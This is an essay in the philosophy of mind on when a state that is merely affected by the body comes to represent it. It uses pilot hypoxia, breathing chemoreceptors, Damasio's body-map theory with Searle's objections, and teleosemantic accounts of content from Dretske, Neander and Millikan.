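# How Being Affected by Bodily States Becomes Representing Them

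## The difference between being affected and representing

In the philosophy of mind and in cognitive science, a representation is an internal state that is about something, so that it can be accurate or inaccurate, or, if it works like an order, obeyed or disobeyed. Many internal states result from something without being about it. A torch dims as its battery runs down, but nothing in the torch is about the battery. A phone, however, stores a number for its battery's remaining charge, and that number can be wrong, as when the phone dies while showing 20 per cent.

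The same contrast is harder to draw in living bodies. A brain constantly depends on the rest of the body for its fuel, temperature and chemistry, and it also seems to keep track of some of these. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about what keeping track requires beyond dependence. Aviation medicine provides a useful case, because a pilot's brain depends heavily on the oxygen in the blood but keeps track of it poorly.

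### A pilot short of oxygen

Suppose a pilot is flying at 20,000 feet when the cabin slowly loses pressure. The air at that altitude is still about one-fifth oxygen, but its pressure is less than half that at sea level, so less oxygen passes from the lungs into the blood, a shortage called hypoxia. According to *Introduction to Aviation Physiology* (2022), a US Federal Aviation Administration training booklet, hypoxia affects the higher reasoning part of the brain first, so judgement declines from the start. Yet the pilot may feel euphoric, which the booklet ranks as probably the most dangerous symptom because a euphoric pilot stops caring much about anyone's safety. Boshers, in *Beware of Hypoxia*, an article for pilots, adds that the condition is painless and that the human body has no effective warning system against it. *Effects of acute hypoxic exposure on multiple-object tracking ability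 of flight trainees* cites the crash of Helios Airways Flight 522, whose crew did not recognise that the cabin had lost pressure.

The urge to breathe depends mainly on carbon dioxide. Cells burn glucose with oxygen and release carbon dioxide, which combines with water to form carbonic acid. The acid splits and releases hydrogen ions, the particles that make a liquid acidic. Chemoreceptors, cells that respond to the chemistry around them, react to those ions. The FAA booklet describes the ones in the carotid and aortic bodies, beside the large arteries of the neck and chest. Clark (2022), in *Gas Related Problems related to Spacesuits*, adds a second set inside the brain. Carbon dioxide can cross from the blood into the brain, though hydrogen ions cannot, and it forms acid there that sets off these central receptors. Carbon dioxide in the arteries is normally near 40 mmHg (millimetres of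 mercury, a unit of pressure used here to measure how much gas the blood carries). According to Clark, a rise of just 5 mmHg is enough to double the volume of air a person breathes.

Oxygen has a much weaker effect on breathing than carbon dioxide does. According to *The Fundamentals of Respiratory Physiology to Manage the COVID-19 Pandemic*, arterial oxygen can fall from its normal level to 60 mmHg with only a marginal effect on breathing, which then increases steeply as oxygen falls from 60 to 30. This increase partly counteracts itself, because a person who breathes harder exhales more carbon dioxide. In the FAA's figures for the air sacs of the lungs, oxygen drops from 103 mmHg at sea level to 33 at 20,000 feet, while carbon dioxide drops from 40 to 30. A drop in carbon dioxide normally reduces breathing, and Haddon et al. (2023) note that it can oppose the increase caused by low oxygen.

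The body does signal low oxygen to some extent. The carotid bodies respond to it, and *Physiology of nitrogen* makes a good case that they contribute to the feeling of air hunger as well as to breathing. People who inhale low-oxygen air before holding their breath give up sooner, and this effect is largely absent in patients whose carotid bodies have been surgically removed. Oxygen is also not intrinsically hard to monitor. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Regulating breathing requires feedback* points out that in water-breathing animals the priorities are reversed and oxygen is the main signal.

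In mammals, though, low oxygen may impair thinking before the body responds much to it. Shaw, Cabre and Gant (2021), in *Hypoxic Hypoxia and Brain Function in Military Aviation*, list impaired performance on novel or highly complex tasks between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, where arterial oxygen is still between 80 and 60 mmHg and breathing has barely begun to respond. It is unclear how far impairment precedes the response, because *Cognitive Framework for Aircraft Piloting* finds mixed results between about 8,000 and 15,000 feet and consistent impairment only in a higher range that starts at roughly 12,500 feet. At those heights, pilots still don't notice their impairment, even though their carotid bodies are responding to the low oxygen.

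### Terms for the case

Both gases matter to homeostasis, the process that keeps bodily quantities within the range in which the organism survives. Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal condition, such as blood chemistry, heartbeat and the stretch of organs. Camara, Filippetti and Sel, in *Neurophysiological dynamics of visceral signals in emotion, self and bodily consciousness*, describe three routes by which this information reaches the brain: nerves (chiefly the vagus and the spinal nerves), hormones in the bloodstream, and immune signals of infection and inflammation.

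The pilot's failing judgement is a case of causal affection, meaning that a state of the body changes the system, whether or not anything in the system is about that state. The shortage arrives through the blood rather than a nerve, but that cannot be what distinguishes this case from interoception, because interoception also includes hormonal signals, which arrive through the blood too.

Reliable covariation is not enough to make one state represent another. Two things covary when they change together reliably, as a sensor's output does with temperature. Above about 15,000 feet, a pilot's judgement covaries fairly well with blood oxygen. So does the colour of the pilot's fingernails, which turn blue. The FAA booklet distinguishes signs, which an observer can detect, from symptoms, which the hypoxic person can sense. A flight surgeon can treat blue nails as a sign, but the pilot's own body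 makes no use of their colour. The body does use the firing of its chemoreceptors, which drives a breathing centre in the brainstem that adjusts the work of the chest muscles and diaphragm. The breathing centre is therefore a consumer, the part of a system that uses an internal state to guide what it does next.

If the firing represents something, it is the vehicle, the physical state that does the representing. Its content is what it conveys about its subject, perhaps that carbon dioxide is high. The firing has a rate and a location, which the content lacks, and only the content can be false. Whether the firing has any content is still open, and finding a consumer does not settle it. The float in a toilet cistern has something like a consumer in the valve it closes, but few people would say that the float represents the water level.

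A belief is an uncontroversial example of a representation. Shaw and colleagues report a training study in which 17% of participants started their emergency procedures without being hypoxic. They presumably believed, wrongly, that they were short of oxygen. Such a belief is a misrepresentation because it is wrong about its own subject, not merely because it has an unusual cause. Neurons that lack oxygen work badly, but they are not wrong about anything.

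### Four tests for a theory of representation

Philosophers have many theories of what gives a state its content, and they expect a good theory to pass some version of four tests. The carbon dioxide receptors are a good case for applying these tests, because it isn't obvious in advance whether the receptors represent carbon dioxide or are only affected by it.

A theory has to specify what the state is about. This is hard for the receptors because their firing covaries with every link in a causal chain. Exercise speeds up metabolism, which releases carbon dioxide. The carbon dioxide crosses into the brain and forms acid, which makes the receptor fire. The firing might be about the acid at the receptor's surface, the carbon dioxide in the arteries, or the body's need for more air. Covariation alone does not determine which, because in ordinary life all three rise and fall together. A theory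 should either identify one of them as the content or give a principled reason why the content is no more definite than that.

A state that represents something must be able to misrepresent it. Divers used to hyperventilate before going under so that they could hold their breath for longer. Rapid breathing at rest barely changes blood oxygen but lowers carbon dioxide, which delays the urge to breathe, and the FAA booklet notes that divers often passed out. Their receptors were accurate if the firing represents carbon dioxide, which really was low, but disastrously wrong if it represents the need for air. We therefore have to know what a state represents before we can say whether it is in error, and a theory on which a state represents whatever triggers it would make error impossible. In the pilot's case, carbon dioxide is low at 20,000 feet, as the central receptors indicate, so perhaps they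 don't misrepresent oxygen because they don't represent it at all.

The content also has to help explain what the system does. A physiologist can fully describe how acid leads to firing and firing to muscle contraction without mentioning what anything is about. Anyone who adds that the firing represents carbon dioxide must say what this explains. Plausibly, it explains why breathing harder suits the situation, and why the same mechanism stopped suiting it in the diver's case. In the pilot's case, lack of oxygen explains why impaired judgement leads to a mistake in a fuel calculation, and supposing that the calculation is about oxygen adds nothing to the explanation.

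Finally, a theory must not count every effect as a representation. It has to exclude blue fingernails, sunburn and the dim torch. This requirement is in tension with the others. A standard loose enough to admit the receptors easily may also admit the fingernails. A much stricter standard excludes the fingernails but may also exclude the receptors and much of what physiologists routinely call signalling.

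### Three questions that are easy to confuse

If a theory passes all four tests and implies that some brain state represents the body, that still doesn't settle whether the state is felt or whether the system knows it has that state. People often confuse these questions with the question of whether the state represents the body, partly because the answer to all three seems to be yes in a familiar case like hunger.

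Dellantonio (2024), in *Internal perception*, discusses an example about the same carbon dioxide receptors, from the philosopher Mohan Matthen, that separates being affected from representing. Matthen argues that the receptors regulate breathing but that people do not experience what they convey. At most, someone notices breathing hard and infers that carbon dioxide must be high. Dellantonio agrees that the receptors give rise to no perception, because on this view perception has to be conscious. This conclusion concerns only what people feel, and leaves open whether the receptors' firing represents carbon dioxide without anyone feeling it.

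Even on the question of feeling, the example is less clean than it first appears. According to *Acute dyspnea in the emergency department*, a rise in carbon dioxide can by itself make healthy people breathless, with 4 mmHg being enough, and the act of breathing markedly reduces the sensation. So the regulation may go unfelt mainly while it is succeeding. What people feel when it fails is air hunger, and they can feel it keenly without having heard of carbon dioxide. Physicians have their own reasons for keeping the sensation apart from the mechanism: *The pathophysiology of ‘happy’ hypoxemia in COVID-19* distinguishes dyspnoea, the feeling of laboured breathing, from breathing that is merely faster or deeper. (Why any bodily process should come with a feeling at all is the hard problem of consciousness, which is a different question again.)

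People can also feel the effects of a bodily state without recognizing the state. In *Hypoxia awareness and symptom dynamics under aviation-related simulated exposure* (Hanakova, Socha and colleagues, 2026), 23 people breathed through a mask for two 15-minute sessions, first ordinary air and then a mixture with 9% oxygen, equivalent to an altitude of 20,300 feet. Nobody knew which session was which. On the low-oxygen mixture, blood oxygen fell in every participant, and participants rated their breathing as less comfortable, with ratings worsening over the session. But only 13 of the 23 reported that they were hypoxic, and 5 had reported it on ordinary air. The study found no correlation between discomfort and the size of the drop in oxygen, although with so few people it could easily have missed a modest one. Because the low-oxygen session always came second, some of the discomfort may have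 come from wearing the mask again. Participants showed no measurable impairment on two cognitive tests, so impaired judgement is not an obvious explanation for why ten of them failed to recognize their hypoxia.

Those ten could rate their own breathing, so they knew how it felt, but they didn't know the bodily condition behind it. Any claim about whether they knew must therefore specify what they knew. Training can supply part of the missing knowledge. In a survey of 341 military aircrew, *Contributions of Hypoxia-Awareness Training to the Familiarization of Personal Symptoms* found 46 who had been hypoxic in flight. Most of them had noticed it because they recognised sensations from earlier sessions in an altitude chamber, where they had learned to treat those sensations as evidence of hypoxia. A fingertip oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen from the colour of the blood, would have given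 them the same knowledge without their having to feel anything. Hypoxia also weakens an ability that this training relies on. Shaw and colleagues report that it makes people worse at noticing that their own thinking has declined.

The pilot's euphoria is harder to classify. The pilot feels well and knows it, without knowing why, but the feeling may not represent anything. If it represents the condition of the body, as Antonio Damasio's view that feelings rest on the brain's maps of the body would suggest, then it is false. If it represents nothing, then lack of oxygen has altered the pilot's mood much as a stiff drink would, and the euphoria is a symptom that can't be true or false.

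## Damasio's account of body maps and feelings

Antonio Damasio, a neuroscientist at the University of Southern California, has argued since the early 1990s that feelings such as hunger and pain are experiences of the body's own condition, and that consciousness arises from them. William James had proposed in 1890 that feelings come from sensing the body. Damasio adds that the brain does this sensing through body maps, patterns of neural activity whose layout corresponds to features of the body's state. If he is right, a thirsty animal differs from a torch with a low battery because the animal's brain contains a map of the body's condition.

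### How dehydration becomes thirst

When an animal loses water, its blood becomes more concentrated. A barrier keeps much of what circulates in the blood out of most of the brain, but a few small structures lack it. One of them, the subfornical organ, responds directly to the level of salt in the blood. Signals about other bodily changes reach the brain through the vagus nerve, which runs from the heart, lungs and gut to the brainstem, the stalk between the brain and the spinal cord. Thin fibres from nearly every tissue also enter the spinal cord, and their activity varies with temperature, injury, acidity, oxygen and carbon dioxide.

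These signals converge in the brainstem, in clusters of neurons where different places correspond to different parts or conditions of the body. Damasio thinks the upper brainstem is the lowest level at which the signals combine into one map of the whole body. Most of the signals then pass through the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain, to the cortex, where the brain maps the body again in finer detail. This happens in the insula, a fold of cortex beneath the temples, and in the somatosensory cortices, which also deal with touch.

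The map sets off what Damasio calls an action programme, an inborn set of physiological responses. In thirst, the mouth dries and the kidneys release less water. Damasio classes thirst as a drive because it serves a basic need. He reserves "emotion" for programmes that outside events usually trigger, and he means only the bodily actions. When someone sees a bear, their heart speeds up, cortisol enters their blood and their face takes on an expression of fear. These actions change the body and so alter the map, and the programme stops once the map is back to normal. A feeling is the mental experience of the resulting body state. "Fear" can therefore mean either the racing heart or the experience of it, and Damasio thinks the racing heart can occur without the experience.

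The map starts and stops corrections, so it has a consumer, unlike the pilot's blue fingernails. But this process doesn't require anyone to feel anything. Damasio conceded in 2013 that the body regulates heart rate, hormones and immunity without any experience, and he inferred that maps may have evolved before feelings. He also conceded that nobody had fully identified the conditions under which a mapped change becomes a felt one, though he suggested that wakefulness and intensity were among them. In his sketch, a slight disturbance excites few nerve fibres and the body barely reacts. A moderate one excites enough fibres to trigger automatic corrections, and a severe one excites so many that the person feels it too. This is a reasonable guess about when feelings occur, but it doesn't explain why exciting more of the same fibres should produce a feeling.

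Damasio holds that the function of feelings is to make behaviour more flexible. Because feelings are pleasant or unpleasant, they force an animal to attend to its condition and help it learn what caused a problem and what fixed it. In *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness*, Singer and Damasio (2025) make the stronger claim that feelings could not guide adaptive responses if the organism were not conscious of them. Cooperman (2026) makes the same point in *Maybe Consciousness Is Not That Hard*, an essay on Damasio's latest book, saying that without conscious feelings we would starve or freeze.

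This is hard to reconcile with the concession that unfelt maps already guide corrections. Perhaps only some corrections need feelings. The kidneys can save water without anyone feeling thirsty, but finding a tap in an unfamiliar building takes flexible behaviour, which thirst plausibly helps with. Even so, the argument shows only that feelings are useful for such behaviour, not that they are necessary.

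### The self and the "as-if" body

In *Self Comes to Mind* (2010), Damasio builds a theory of consciousness on these maps. As the philosopher John Searle summarised it in a 2011 review for The New York Review of Books, the brain first forms images, which are momentary patterns on sheets of neurons. Damasio counts these images as part of the mind even though they start out unconscious, and he thinks they become conscious when the brain adds a self.

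The self begins with the protoself, a collection of neural patterns that map the most stable aspects of the body's physical structure from moment to moment. The protoself produces "primordial feelings", which are in the background throughout waking life. The core self arises when an object changes the protoself. Suppose someone touches a hot kettle. The brain forms an image of the kettle, the burn alters the body map, and a further sequence of images portrays the kettle as affecting the body. According to Damasio, the person is then conscious of the kettle, and conscious of it as something happening to them. Memories and social identity make up a further layer, the autobiographical self.

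Damasio also holds that the brain can change its body maps without changing the body. When someone recalls a fright, or watches a stranger trap a finger in a door, the regions that map the body may take on the pattern that a real reaction would have produced, while the heart beats as before. Damasio calls this the "as-if body loop". Some indirect evidence for it comes from a study of 108 people with localised brain damage, in which recognising emotions from facial expressions depended on somatosensory regions of the right hemisphere. This would be expected if people recognise another person's fear partly by simulating it. But those regions might contribute in some other way, and recognising fear isn't the same as feeling it.

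The as-if loop matters for representation because it lets the brain's map of the body differ from the body's actual state. A pattern that normally goes with a racing heart can occur while the heart is calm. Whether this is an error seems to depend on how the rest of the brain uses the pattern. If the brain responds by trying to slow the heart, the pattern looks like a misrepresentation. If the pattern only helps someone guess how a stranger feels, it is closer to imagination, and it is no more mistaken than the altimeter in a flight simulator. The pattern's layout could be identical in both cases, so layout alone can't determine what a map represents.

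### Patients without an insula

If feelings depend on body maps, damage to the relevant map should abolish them. In *How do you feel — now?* (2009), Craig argued that the insula, especially its front part, is the basis of human awareness of feelings. Damasio, Damasio and Tranel tested this idea in *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula* (2013), which describes a man they call Patient B. In October 1975, when he was 48, he developed herpes simplex encephalitis, with fever, confusion, seizures and three days of coma. He was stable within a month, but scans showed that the disease had completely destroyed the insula on both sides of his brain.

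Patient B still had every kind of feeling that the researchers examined. He felt pain, pleasure, itch, tickle, hunger, thirst and a full bladder. He could also be happy, sad, apprehensive, irritated or compassionate. Feelings seemed to dominate his mental life, and his main concern was immediate comfort. In *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula, Anterior Cingulate*, Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012) studied a patient who had lost much of the anterior cingulate and medial prefrontal cortex as well as the insula. They found that his self-awareness had survived.

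These cases are strong evidence that people can feel without an insula, but weaker evidence about what the insula does in a healthy brain, because the rest of the brain may compensate for its loss. Two other people with substantial insular damage could still judge how painful a stimulus was, but their primary somatosensory cortex on the damaged side was far more active than in healthy people. Damage to one insula makes people worse at telling one temperature or one painful stimulus from another. Damasio concludes that the brainstem generates feelings, and that the insula refines them and connects them to memory, language and reasoning.

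Patient B's case alone can't establish that last part, since he still had plenty of cortex, so Damasio draws on other cases. Monkeys and people with damage to the somatosensory areas on both sides still behave as though they have feelings, although the damage was never complete. Children born without a cerebral cortex do too, but their behaviour is the only evidence that they feel. Damage to the back of the upper brainstem, where the maps are, causes coma or a vegetative state, whereas damage to the front can leave a person almost completely paralysed but still conscious and able to feel. In an interview for Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), Damasio gives the brainstem patients as the main reason for his growing confidence.

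The coma cases don't show that feelings are produced in the damaged part of the brainstem, because that part also contains the reticular formation and other systems that keep the brain awake. Damasio himself lists wakefulness as a separate condition for feeling, so a comatose patient might have lost wakefulness rather than the maps.

The evidence from these patients cannot settle whether the maps represent anything. Craig and Damasio both believe that feelings rest on representations of the body, but they disagree about where in the brain the crucial ones are. Someone who thought that brainstem activity causes feelings without representing the body would predict the same results.

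### From a picture of the body to a mixture with it

Since about 2021, Damasio has put less weight on maps and more on physical contact between nerves and the rest of the body. *Interoception and the origin of feelings* (2021), by Gil Carvalho and Damasio, still defines feelings as conscious mental events that represent body states, but it explains them partly by a unique interaction between the nervous system and the body. The brain both senses the gut and acts on it through nerves and hormones, while chemicals from the gut act on the nerves. By contrast, looking at a tree does nothing to the tree. By 2022, Antonio Damasio and Hanna Damasio were describing feelings as hybrids that belong to both sides of this exchange. A review of Damasio's book, *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious*, quotes him as calling them "at once mental and physical".

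The proposed mechanism depends on myelin, the fatty sheath that insulates many nerve fibres and speeds up their signals. About 80 per cent of the fibres in the vagus nerve have no myelin, and most of the rest have little. Their signals are slow, but their surfaces are exposed. Singer and Damasio describe several consequences:

- Chemicals in the surrounding fluid can affect a fibre along its length, and not only at its ending or at a synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another.
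- The electric fields of tightly packed fibres can alter the activity of their neighbours, which physiologists call ephaptic coupling.
- In places without the blood–brain barrier, substances in the blood can reach neurons directly.

Singer and Damasio say that the body and the nervous system "comingle" in these arrangements. They contrast this with vision and hearing, which they think produce only a sketch of their objects.

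Some of this physiology is well established, but its connection to feeling is speculative. Singer and Damasio acknowledge that ephaptic coupling in the interoceptive system still needs confirmation. Physiologists also think it occurs in the olfactory nerve and have found it in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement, so it can't be enough to produce feelings of the body. Loops between brain and body can also be described without reference to feelings. According to a review of Joseph LeDoux's book *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, LeDoux describes much the same loops without mentioning feelings at that level.

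The hybrid view is also hard to reconcile with the as-if loop. If a feeling consists partly of what the viscera are doing, a simulated fright with a calm heart should be a different kind of state from a real one. Damasio could accept this and say that simulated feelings are fainter, or that they get their character from earlier episodes in which the body did take part. He would then have to accept that a map can contribute to a feeling even when it does not match the body's present state.

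Damasio and Damasio (2023), in *Sensing is a far cry from sentience*, distinguish sensing from sentience and reject the suggestion that plants might be sentient. They argue that plants detect changes and respond appropriately, but that sentience implies feeling, experience and subjectivity, none of which sensing implies. *I Feel, Therefore I Am* (2021), a Marginalian essay on Damasio's work, notes that in his view even bacteria can sense. If we also count unfelt body maps, an organism might sense its condition without mapping it, map it without feeling it, or sense, map and feel it.

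Damasio holds that representation requires more than sensing. He told Nautilus that only organisms with nervous systems can represent their own state, and that an organism without one does not have information about its own body. The second claim seems too strong. When a bacterium runs short of a nutrient, some internal state covaries with the shortage, and the bacterium uses that state to adjust its chemistry. Damasio could more plausibly say that a bacterium has no map, but then he would need to explain why representation requires one, since the phone's battery reading can be wrong without being a map.

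### Searle's objections

Searle admired *Self Comes to Mind* but thought it left out the essential step. Damasio writes that neural patterns represent things and events, and Searle asks what fact about a pattern makes it "of" anything. A pain in the thigh or a thought about lunch has a specific content, but in Searle's view, Damasio never says what the content of a map is.

Damasio's account allows a reply. Low blood sugar produces a certain pattern in the brainstem, which sets off a search for food that ends when blood sugar recovers. It is natural to say that the pattern is about low blood sugar, because low blood sugar causes it and the behaviour it produces makes sense only if blood sugar is low. This is a better answer than appealing to covariation alone, and it would explain why the body map has content while the fingernails have none.

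The reply works less well when several bodily conditions occur together, as in Damasio's own example of air hunger. He told Nautilus that a person deprived of oxygen becomes agitated because the brainstem detects the lack of oxygen, and Singer and Damasio list hypoxia among the states that people spontaneously feel. The pilot's euphoria counts against both statements as they stand, as does the fact that carbon dioxide plays a larger part than oxygen in the urge to breathe. Knowing roughly what triggers the map and what it makes a person do therefore isn't enough to determine which gas the map is about.

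Searle also doubts that the maps are mental. The image on the retina is a map, since its layout matches the scene, but nobody sees their own retinal image. It is a stage on the way to seeing, and Searle suspects that many of Damasio's maps are likewise stages on the way to a mental state.

Damasio can concede that the retinal image isn't mental and still claim that body maps represent the body, because a state can represent something without being mental, as the phone's stored number does. The retinal image is a problem for his bolder claim that a mind is made of maps. He might answer that body maps differ from it because people sometimes feel what body maps portray. But people also see what the retinal image portrays, and Searle's point is that this doesn't make the image part of the mind.

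Searle's last objection is to Damasio's claim that images become conscious when they encounter a self. If the self is unconscious, Searle argues, Damasio hasn't explained why the encounter should produce consciousness, and if it is already conscious, Damasio is using consciousness to explain consciousness. Searle thinks the text points to the second option, because Damasio describes the self in terms of "primordial feelings" and at one point makes conscious qualities the "grounding" of the protoself.

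The better reply is that the protoself is unconscious. Unconscious parts can combine to produce something conscious without any circularity, and Searle himself believes that neurons do this. Damasio would then need to explain how the parts combine to produce consciousness, and his 2013 admission that the conditions for feeling are not fully known suggests that he did not have an explanation.

His later work takes the opposite approach. In *Homeostatic Feelings and the Emergence of Consciousness* (2024), Antonio and Hanna Damasio derive consciousness from three processes: the continuous generation of feelings from inside the body, the production of images from a sensory perspective, and the integration of the two. Singer and Damasio call the bodily feelings "spontaneously conscious" and build the self out of them. This is no longer circular, because the theory doesn't use the self to explain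 the feelings. But it now starts from conscious feelings, so it depends on the claim that comingling produces them, the part with the least evidence.

### Whether contact makes a map "of" the body

The hybrid view might also seem to answer Searle's question about content. If the nervous system and the body are mixed together, perhaps the map is not separate from the body it maps, so no theory of content is needed to connect them.

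Contact may explain why an animal's hunger concerns its own body and no other, since no other body touches those nerves. But it doesn't determine what the hunger conveys about that body. A chemical that seeps onto a bare nerve fibre changes the fibre, but so far this is only a causal effect. Their closeness doesn't make the change accurate or inaccurate.

Damasio could drop the idea that feelings are accurate or inaccurate and say that a feeling is the interaction between the body and the nervous system. Then Searle's question would no longer arise, but feelings would no longer represent anything either. Singer and Damasio don't do this, since they still write of maps that represent the state of the body. So the hybrid view replaces Searle's question with the question of how a bodily condition comes to be felt. Damasio's best answer to Searle's question is still the older one, which appeals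 to what causes a map and what the map corrects.

### How researchers use the word "representation"

Damasio calls a neural pattern a representation without saying what makes it one, and he is not unusual in this. *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (Favela and Machery, 2023) reports a survey completed by 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers. Participants read about experiments in which part of the brain reacted to pictures of faces, then rated their agreement with six descriptions of that reaction on a seven-point scale. Three of the descriptions implied that the activity was about something: it represented the faces, was about them, or identified them. Two were causal, namely that the brain responded to the faces or processed them. The sixth was that the activity carried information about them.

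A very large majority in each discipline said that cognition involves representations. Yet when neuroscientists and psychologists were asked about a particular case involving faces, on average they neither agreed nor disagreed that the brain was "representing" them. Answers clustered around the middle, so the average did not come from strong agreement and strong disagreement cancelling out. They were more willing to say that the brain responded to the faces, processed them or carried information about them.

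Favela and Machery also varied the stories to see what would change participants' answers. Whether the activity came from one neuron or a whole brain area made very little difference. Psychologists were more willing to call the activity a representation when the area reacted only to faces than when it also reacted to houses, but among neuroscientists the effect was too small to be significant. Telling participants that the area belonged to a wider network for recognising faces had no detectable effect on whether they called its activity a representation. In the last study, an area that normally reacts to faces reacted once to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to deny that it had misrepresented the house, and philosophers were less reluctant to call it an error.

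These results don't show that brains lack representations, and the stories were about faces rather than the inside of the body. The participants may also have had good reasons for their caution. Belonging to a network is a weaker condition than having a consumer that uses the signal to correct something, as Damasio's maps do, and one stray reaction to a house is weak evidence of a mistake. But most philosophers hold that a state that can't misrepresent doesn't represent at all. If many neuroscientists use the word without that requirement, the fact that they call something a body map is weak evidence that it is about the body in the sense Searle was asking for.

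Favela and Machery suggest that researchers could either make the concept of representation more precise or stop using it, and they don't favor either option. Much of Damasio's account of thirst would still hold without the concept. Concentrated blood changes the brainstem, the brainstem changes the kidneys, and the process stops when the blood recovers. But his claim that feelings portray the body depends on the concept, and to keep that claim he needs an account of when a body map is wrong.

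## The view that a bodily signal represents what it has the function of indicating

A petrol gauge that sticks at "full" is wrong once the tank runs low, because car makers fit gauges to show how much fuel is left. Natural selection and learning may likewise give body maps in the brainstem a function, and then a map could be wrong in much the same way. Philosophers call theories that explain content partly by what a signal is for teleosemantic. Fred Dretske, Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan developed the best-known ones, which differ on what a thirsty animal's brain represents.

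### Information and error

Dretske started from information, which he defined in 1981 using conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. According to The Informational Turn's *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske’s Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a signal r carries the information that s is F when two conditions hold:

P(s is F | r, k) = 1

P(s is F | k) < 1

Here k stands for what the receiver already knows. The signal has to make it certain that s is F, and the receiver must not have been certain of this beforehand. A review of *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* repeats Dretske's example of a car's petrol gauge, which carries information about the tank only if its reading makes the state of the tank certain. Dretske (1983), in *Knowledge and the flow of information*, used this notion of information to define knowledge as belief produced by information,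 which may be why he made the notion so strict.

In a simplified account of the neurons that make a dehydrated animal drink, each neuron loses water and shrinks as the blood gets saltier, which changes the tension in its membrane and makes it fire. If such a neuron also fires at random once in a while, as neurons do, its firing never makes it quite certain that the blood is salty. By Dretske's definition, the firing therefore doesn't carry that information at all. In *Probability and information*, Suppes thought that requiring a probability of exactly 1 was a mistake, though not one fatal to Dretske's general plan.

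A lower threshold would let the neuron carry information, but it wouldn't make it possible for the neuron to misrepresent. If 95 of every 100 firings occur when the blood is salty, the other five are only exceptions to the correlation. Adding that the firing represents whatever causes it doesn't help, because anything that seems to trigger it by mistake then becomes part of what it represents. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates it with a thought that both dogs and blows to the head can cause. On a purely causal theory, the thought would mean "dog or blow to the head" rather than "dog", so it wouldn't be mistaken when a blow to the head caused it.

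Functions can help explain misrepresentation because things can fail to perform their functions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a damaged pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. On the usual account, a trait's function is whatever earlier instances of it did that led natural selection to favour it. Many teleosemanticists think that learning can also give things functions. By 1986 Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. On this view, a neuron with the function of indicating salty blood would misrepresent the blood if it fired when the blood was dilute.

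### What the drinking neuron represents

This still leaves open which function the neuron has. Its firing could be about the tension in its own membrane, the salt in the blood, the body's lack of water or the animal's need to drink. In ordinary dehydration all four occur together, but in other situations some occur without the others.

| Situation | Neuron fires | Membrane tension changed | Blood too salty | Body short of water | Animal needs to drink |
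|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A day without water | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A drip of mannitol, a sugar alcohol that draws water out of cells | Yes | Yes | No | No | Arguably |
| A very salty meal | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The first minutes after drinking enough | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Heavy bleeding | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

(Real thirst neurons are less simple, since they also receive signals about swallowing and blood volume.)

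Dretske found the same problem in bacteria. Some ocean bacteria need to avoid oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that steer them towards magnetic north, which in their habitat leads down into mud with little oxygen. Someone with a bar magnet can steer them up into water with enough oxygen to kill them. This is misrepresentation if the magnets have the function of indicating where there is little oxygen. But if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they indicated it correctly and misrepresented nothing.

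Dretske's solution in 1986 was to require learning. A person can learn that dark urine, a headache or a long run in the heat is a sign of dehydration. Suppose that all of these come to trigger one brain state, which makes the person drink. The person can always learn new cues, so the state doesn't have the function of indicating any fixed set of them. Since what the cues have in common is the lack of water, the state could represent that. The drinking neuron, which is triggered in only one, inborn way, would represent nothing definite. Critics reply that the set of cues is still finite at any given moment. The requirement also seems to rule out error in inborn senses, including a newborn's thirst. Dretske later seems to have dropped it as a general condition, though he still thought that content had to come from learning if it was to explain behaviour.

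For Neander, a sensory system represents what natural selection favoured it for responding to, and a system responds to something only if that thing causes it to do something. This excludes the need to drink, because the benefit that drinking would bring the animal has no effect on the neuron. If a system responds to one link in a causal chain as a means of responding to a more distant one, Neander takes the more distant link to be the content, which excludes the membrane. Deciding between salt and lack of water is harder. Lack of water makes the blood salty, so responding to salt might itself be a means of responding to lack of water. But animals that weren't short of water also benefited from drinking after a salty meal, which suggests that the content is salt.

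Millikan looks instead at the consumer. In the past, drinking helped animals survive when certain conditions held, and the neuron's firing represents the condition that explains that success. Drinking helped when the body needed water, so the firing is about that need. Millikan also treats each signal as a member of a set. In a honeybee's dance, the length and direction of one movement correspond to the distance and direction of nectar. Similarly, fast firing in the neuron might correspond to a great need for water and slow firing to a small one, so that slow firing can be wrong as well. (In Millikan's view, simple signals can also direct behaviour at the same time as they describe something.)

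The theories therefore disagree about when the neuron's signal is wrong. Just after an animal has drunk enough, its blood is still salty, so the neuron's firing is accurate on Neander's theory. On Millikan's theory the firing is inaccurate, because the animal no longer needs to drink. During heavy bleeding the neuron is quiet, which is accurate about the salt level but badly wrong about the animal's need for water.

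Each answer has problems. Drinking also did more good when the water was clean and no crocodile was waiting beside it, so Millikan's theory may imply that the content includes clean water and absent crocodiles. Millikan replies to a similar objection about frogs that the content can't be so specific unless the system producing the signal is sensitive to information about such things. Paul Pietroski raised a different objection using an imaginary species, the kimu. A mutation makes the kimu respond to red, which they enjoy so much that they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from predators called snorf, which is the only reason the mutation spreads. Millikan accepts that the kimu's brain state represents that there are fewer snorf up the hill. Yet the kimu may never have seen a snorf, and they would happily run into a crowd of snorf to reach a red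 flag. Neander's theory gives the more natural answer here, that they represent red.

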